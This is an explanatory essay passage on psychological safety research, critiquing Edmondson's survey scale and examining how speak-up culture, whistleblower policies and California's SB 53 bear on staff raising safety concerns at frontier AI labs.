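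All 217 studies in the review relied on self-report, and none observed behavior. Self-report is a reasonable way to find out what people believe, but it can't show whether those who say it is safe to raise a problem actually raise one. More than half of the samples used Edmondson's scale, and Liu and colleagues rated the evidence for it the least rigorous among the five named measures they compared. They rated a measure by Detert and Burris highest, although only five studies had used it.

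Item 6, which is about teammates not undermining one's efforts, has caused particular trouble. Agreeing with it indicates safety, but its wording is full of negatives. Montenegro‐Méndez, Moriano León and Laguía González (2026), in *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*, gave a Spanish version of the scale to 305 nurses and found that item 6 ran in the opposite direction to the rest. Dropping it raised alpha from .65 to .76. Earlier researchers had noticed that people tend to misread the item. It had worked well enough at the furniture company, where it correlated between .34 and .45 with each of the other six.

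The nursing study also shows how far use of the scale has moved from Edmondson's original purpose of comparing whole teams. Montenegro‐Méndez and colleagues recruited individual nurses across Spain through professional associations, mailing lists and social media, so they could measure how safe each nurse felt but not whether nurses on the same unit felt the same way.

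## How has the idea been applied to AI labs?

No published study appears to have used Edmondson's scale inside a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Much of the debate about these labs is about whether staff who see a danger can say so, which is close to her subject, but few people in it use the term "psychological safety". Most write about speak-up culture, safety culture or whistleblowing, which overlap with Edmondson's concept without matching it. A larger, separate literature covers whether psychological safety helps ordinary companies adopt AI tools. In a survey reported in beSpacific's *Creating psychological safety in the AI era*, 83 percent of executives believed that it did.

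### Why the question arose

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. This put about $2 million of his vested equity at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth at the time, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders at AI companies. More than 500 former employees were bound by such terms, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that AIWI cites. Only five had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

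In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* quotes their claim that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and can't do. The signatories did not trust the companies to share it voluntarily. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise, whereas Edmondson had asked about speaking up to the people someone works with every day.

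The following month, insiders said that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they went to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never barred such disclosures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in October of that year OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

### Who uses the term

The clearest explicit use is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. One of its indicators, on reporting culture, includes "third-party evidence of psychological safety" along with whistleblowing cases, non-disclosure agreements, signals from leaders, leaks, and departures over safety. Its description neither defines psychological safety nor mentions Edmondson, but it sets a target of at least one anonymized survey in which 70 percent or more of staff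 agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". None of the nine company entries reports such a survey. The entries mostly list lawsuits, dismissals, resignations and leaks.

The institute's survey statement resembles Edmondson's item about raising problems and difficult issues, but a company-wide percentage could hide the psychological safety of individual teams, which she was trying to measure. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 30 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. If all 30 testers disagreed with the statement and everyone else agreed, the lab would score 98.5 percent. Edmondson compared team averages, which would have shown the testers' disagreement.

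The institute also treats a low number of public leaks as a good sign, reasoning that the company is dealing with problems internally. That may be true, but staff may also be too frightened to leak. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity with error reports in her hospital study. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the index found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation, which is very weak evidence of what it is like to disagree with a manager there.

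### Similar arguments in other words

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 developers' frameworks, or policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria. One criterion is "speak-up culture", which they group with leaders' stated commitment to safety and staff awareness of risk under the heading of risk culture. They looked for reporting channels and protections for the people who use them. Each criterion is scored from 0 percent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 percent, if the framework meets the highest possible standard.

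Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on speak-up culture, at 90 percent each. In its framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report was about that executive. It also promised protection from retaliation and said it would not use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 earned its score for clearly defined reporting channels. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses.

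These scores are based on documents, not employees' beliefs. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it writes down, or fail to do what it has promised. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A lab could score 90 percent for speak-up culture while its staff were afraid to use any of the channels. Anthropic's score is also for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

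Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, raise a similar concern, drawing on research into industrial disasters. They list cultures of "no bad news" among the conditions that come before accidents, and think organizations should reward "curmudgeons", their word for relentlessly critical thinkers. They have little sympathy for the fear of human extinction in the Right to Warn letter, and reject the framing of AI as a disaster in itself. Their examples also show that speaking up may not be enough. People at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but the organization did not act on what they knew.

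In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, computer scientist Alessia Vlasceanu describes interviews with engineers who worked in organizations "where raising concerns costs you professionally". This is close to what Edmondson meant by interpersonal risk, although the professional harm can come from a promotion committee as easily as from a teammate.

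### Policies, surveys and a law

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had public whistleblowing policies by June 2026. The institute rated all nine from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using what they had published or disclosed in its company survey. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while the other five scored 1.0 or less. Every company got zero for regularly measuring how well its system worked, for instance by tracking retaliation and asking whether the people who made reports were satisfied. All nine also got zero for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

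The index pairs its reporting-culture indicator with a passage on healthy risk culture from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It quotes the example that companies should remind workers of their whistleblower protection policy every year and make it easy to find.

Many insiders do not seem to know about these policies. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, described a survey of lab insiders in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that 55 percent of respondents did not know that their company's policy existed or where to find it. About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, and more than 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch add in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that every respondent doubted that the government would understand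 their concerns and act on them.

Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered the survey, so the 100 percent figure could come from a group too small to mean much. AIWI sent out the survey through its own network and an open call, so people who were already worried may have been more likely to respond.

Two respondents' remarks are closer to Edmondson's subject than the percentages are. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Asking where to find a policy breaks no contract, so that person was probably worried about how others would react to the question.

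AIWI and Coventry University have developed another survey, for staff at six labs, about barriers to speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not compare or rank companies. The results may show what stops people from speaking up in general, but they won't show whether staff feel safer at one lab than at another, or on one team than on another.

California has approached the problem through employment law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, state law already protected workers who reported illegal conduct, but not those who warned of a serious danger that broke no law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025. According to Ganz and Koch, the act protects any employee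 of a frontier developer who reports that the company has violated the act or made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the potential for a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A smaller group of employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents", can also report a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no rule. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that this group is too narrow, because critical safety incidents are defined as involving death, injury or other serious harm. The act also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

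Legislators dropped protections for outside evaluators shortly before the bill passed. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outside evaluator before its release. He says the company dismissed him from the testing program after he took his concerns about its safety measures to the board.

### What the seven items would miss

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI lab thinks the company is about to release a model too early. One of her tests gave a worrying result, the launch is a week away, and she isn't sure the test was sound.

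Edmondson's seven items cover much of what might happen next within the employee's team. The item on asking for help comes first, because she needs someone to check the result. The items on raising problems and taking risks bear on whether her colleagues will hear her out or treat her as an obstacle to the launch. If she is already known as the team's pessimist, the item on rejecting people for being different also applies. The items on undermining and on valued skills indicate whether teammates would take her analysis seriously or quietly work around it. The item on mistakes matters because she may be wrong, and the team could hold a false alarm against her.

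But she could give her team top marks on all seven items and still say nothing to anyone outside it, because an executive who wants the launch to go ahead might sideline her. AIWI describes a similar case, in which Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, had her manager's approval for a paper, but executives blocked its publication and pushed her out.

Her contract and pay could also keep her quiet. Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose large future payouts. OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. If the evaluator is not a citizen, losing her job could also mean losing the right to stay in the country. AIWI's *Publications* lists a 2026 guide for legislators that recommends protections for people whose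 pay is mostly equity and for those at risk of visa retaliation. None of the seven items covers these risks or what would happen if she went to a regulator or a journalist.

Edmondson had seen a version of this problem at the furniture company. In product development team 2, the members who were reluctant to question their assignment were afraid of management. Her survey items refer to "this team", so people in that position could truthfully describe their teammates as supportive and still disagree that it is safe to take a risk on the team, because doing so might get them in trouble with management. A researcher who saw the low score would not know whether they feared their teammates or management. Edmondson's model has no variable for fear of the people above the team's leader.

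Psychological safety and whistleblower protection therefore address different threats. Psychological safety concerns how teammates will react, whereas whistleblower protection is a set of rights against an employer, most of which matter only after someone has made a report. The evaluator's colleagues could not restore her equity even if they were patient with her, and a legal claim against the company would not make them more patient.

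### Why the team still matters

There are good reasons to apply Edmondson's idea to AI labs despite these gaps. Employees may be the only people who can notice some problems, particularly with models that a lab uses internally before outside evaluators have had a chance to test them. People who notice a problem also tend to raise it inside the company first, as they did in all six cases with named whistleblowers that AIWI documents. Most of those cases come from large technology companies, not frontier labs. AIWI also cites a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people who report financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to deal with the problem within their organizations.

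Transformer's article, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, observes that they usually begin with an informal conversation, often more than one. Edmondson studied this kind of moment. If the first colleague or manager to hear a concern reacts badly, the employee may never use an official channel.

This evidence comes only from people who eventually went outside their organizations. It leaves out anyone who mentioned a worry once, got a cold response and dropped it, as well as anyone whose company fixed the problem. AIWI also found 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. AIWI says internal channels in those cases were missing, inadequate or part of the complaint. Some of these people may have had a supportive team, but that would not have been enough.

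Teams may matter most for concerns that are still uncertain. About half of the insiders in AIWI's survey doubted they could judge a risk, and one worried about escalating minor issues into major crises. SB 53 offers little help at that stage, because an employee with one odd test result has no violation to report and can't yet say the danger is catastrophic. The employee first needs a colleague who will go through the result with her, and Edmondson wrote her scale to measure whether people feel able to ask for that kind of help.
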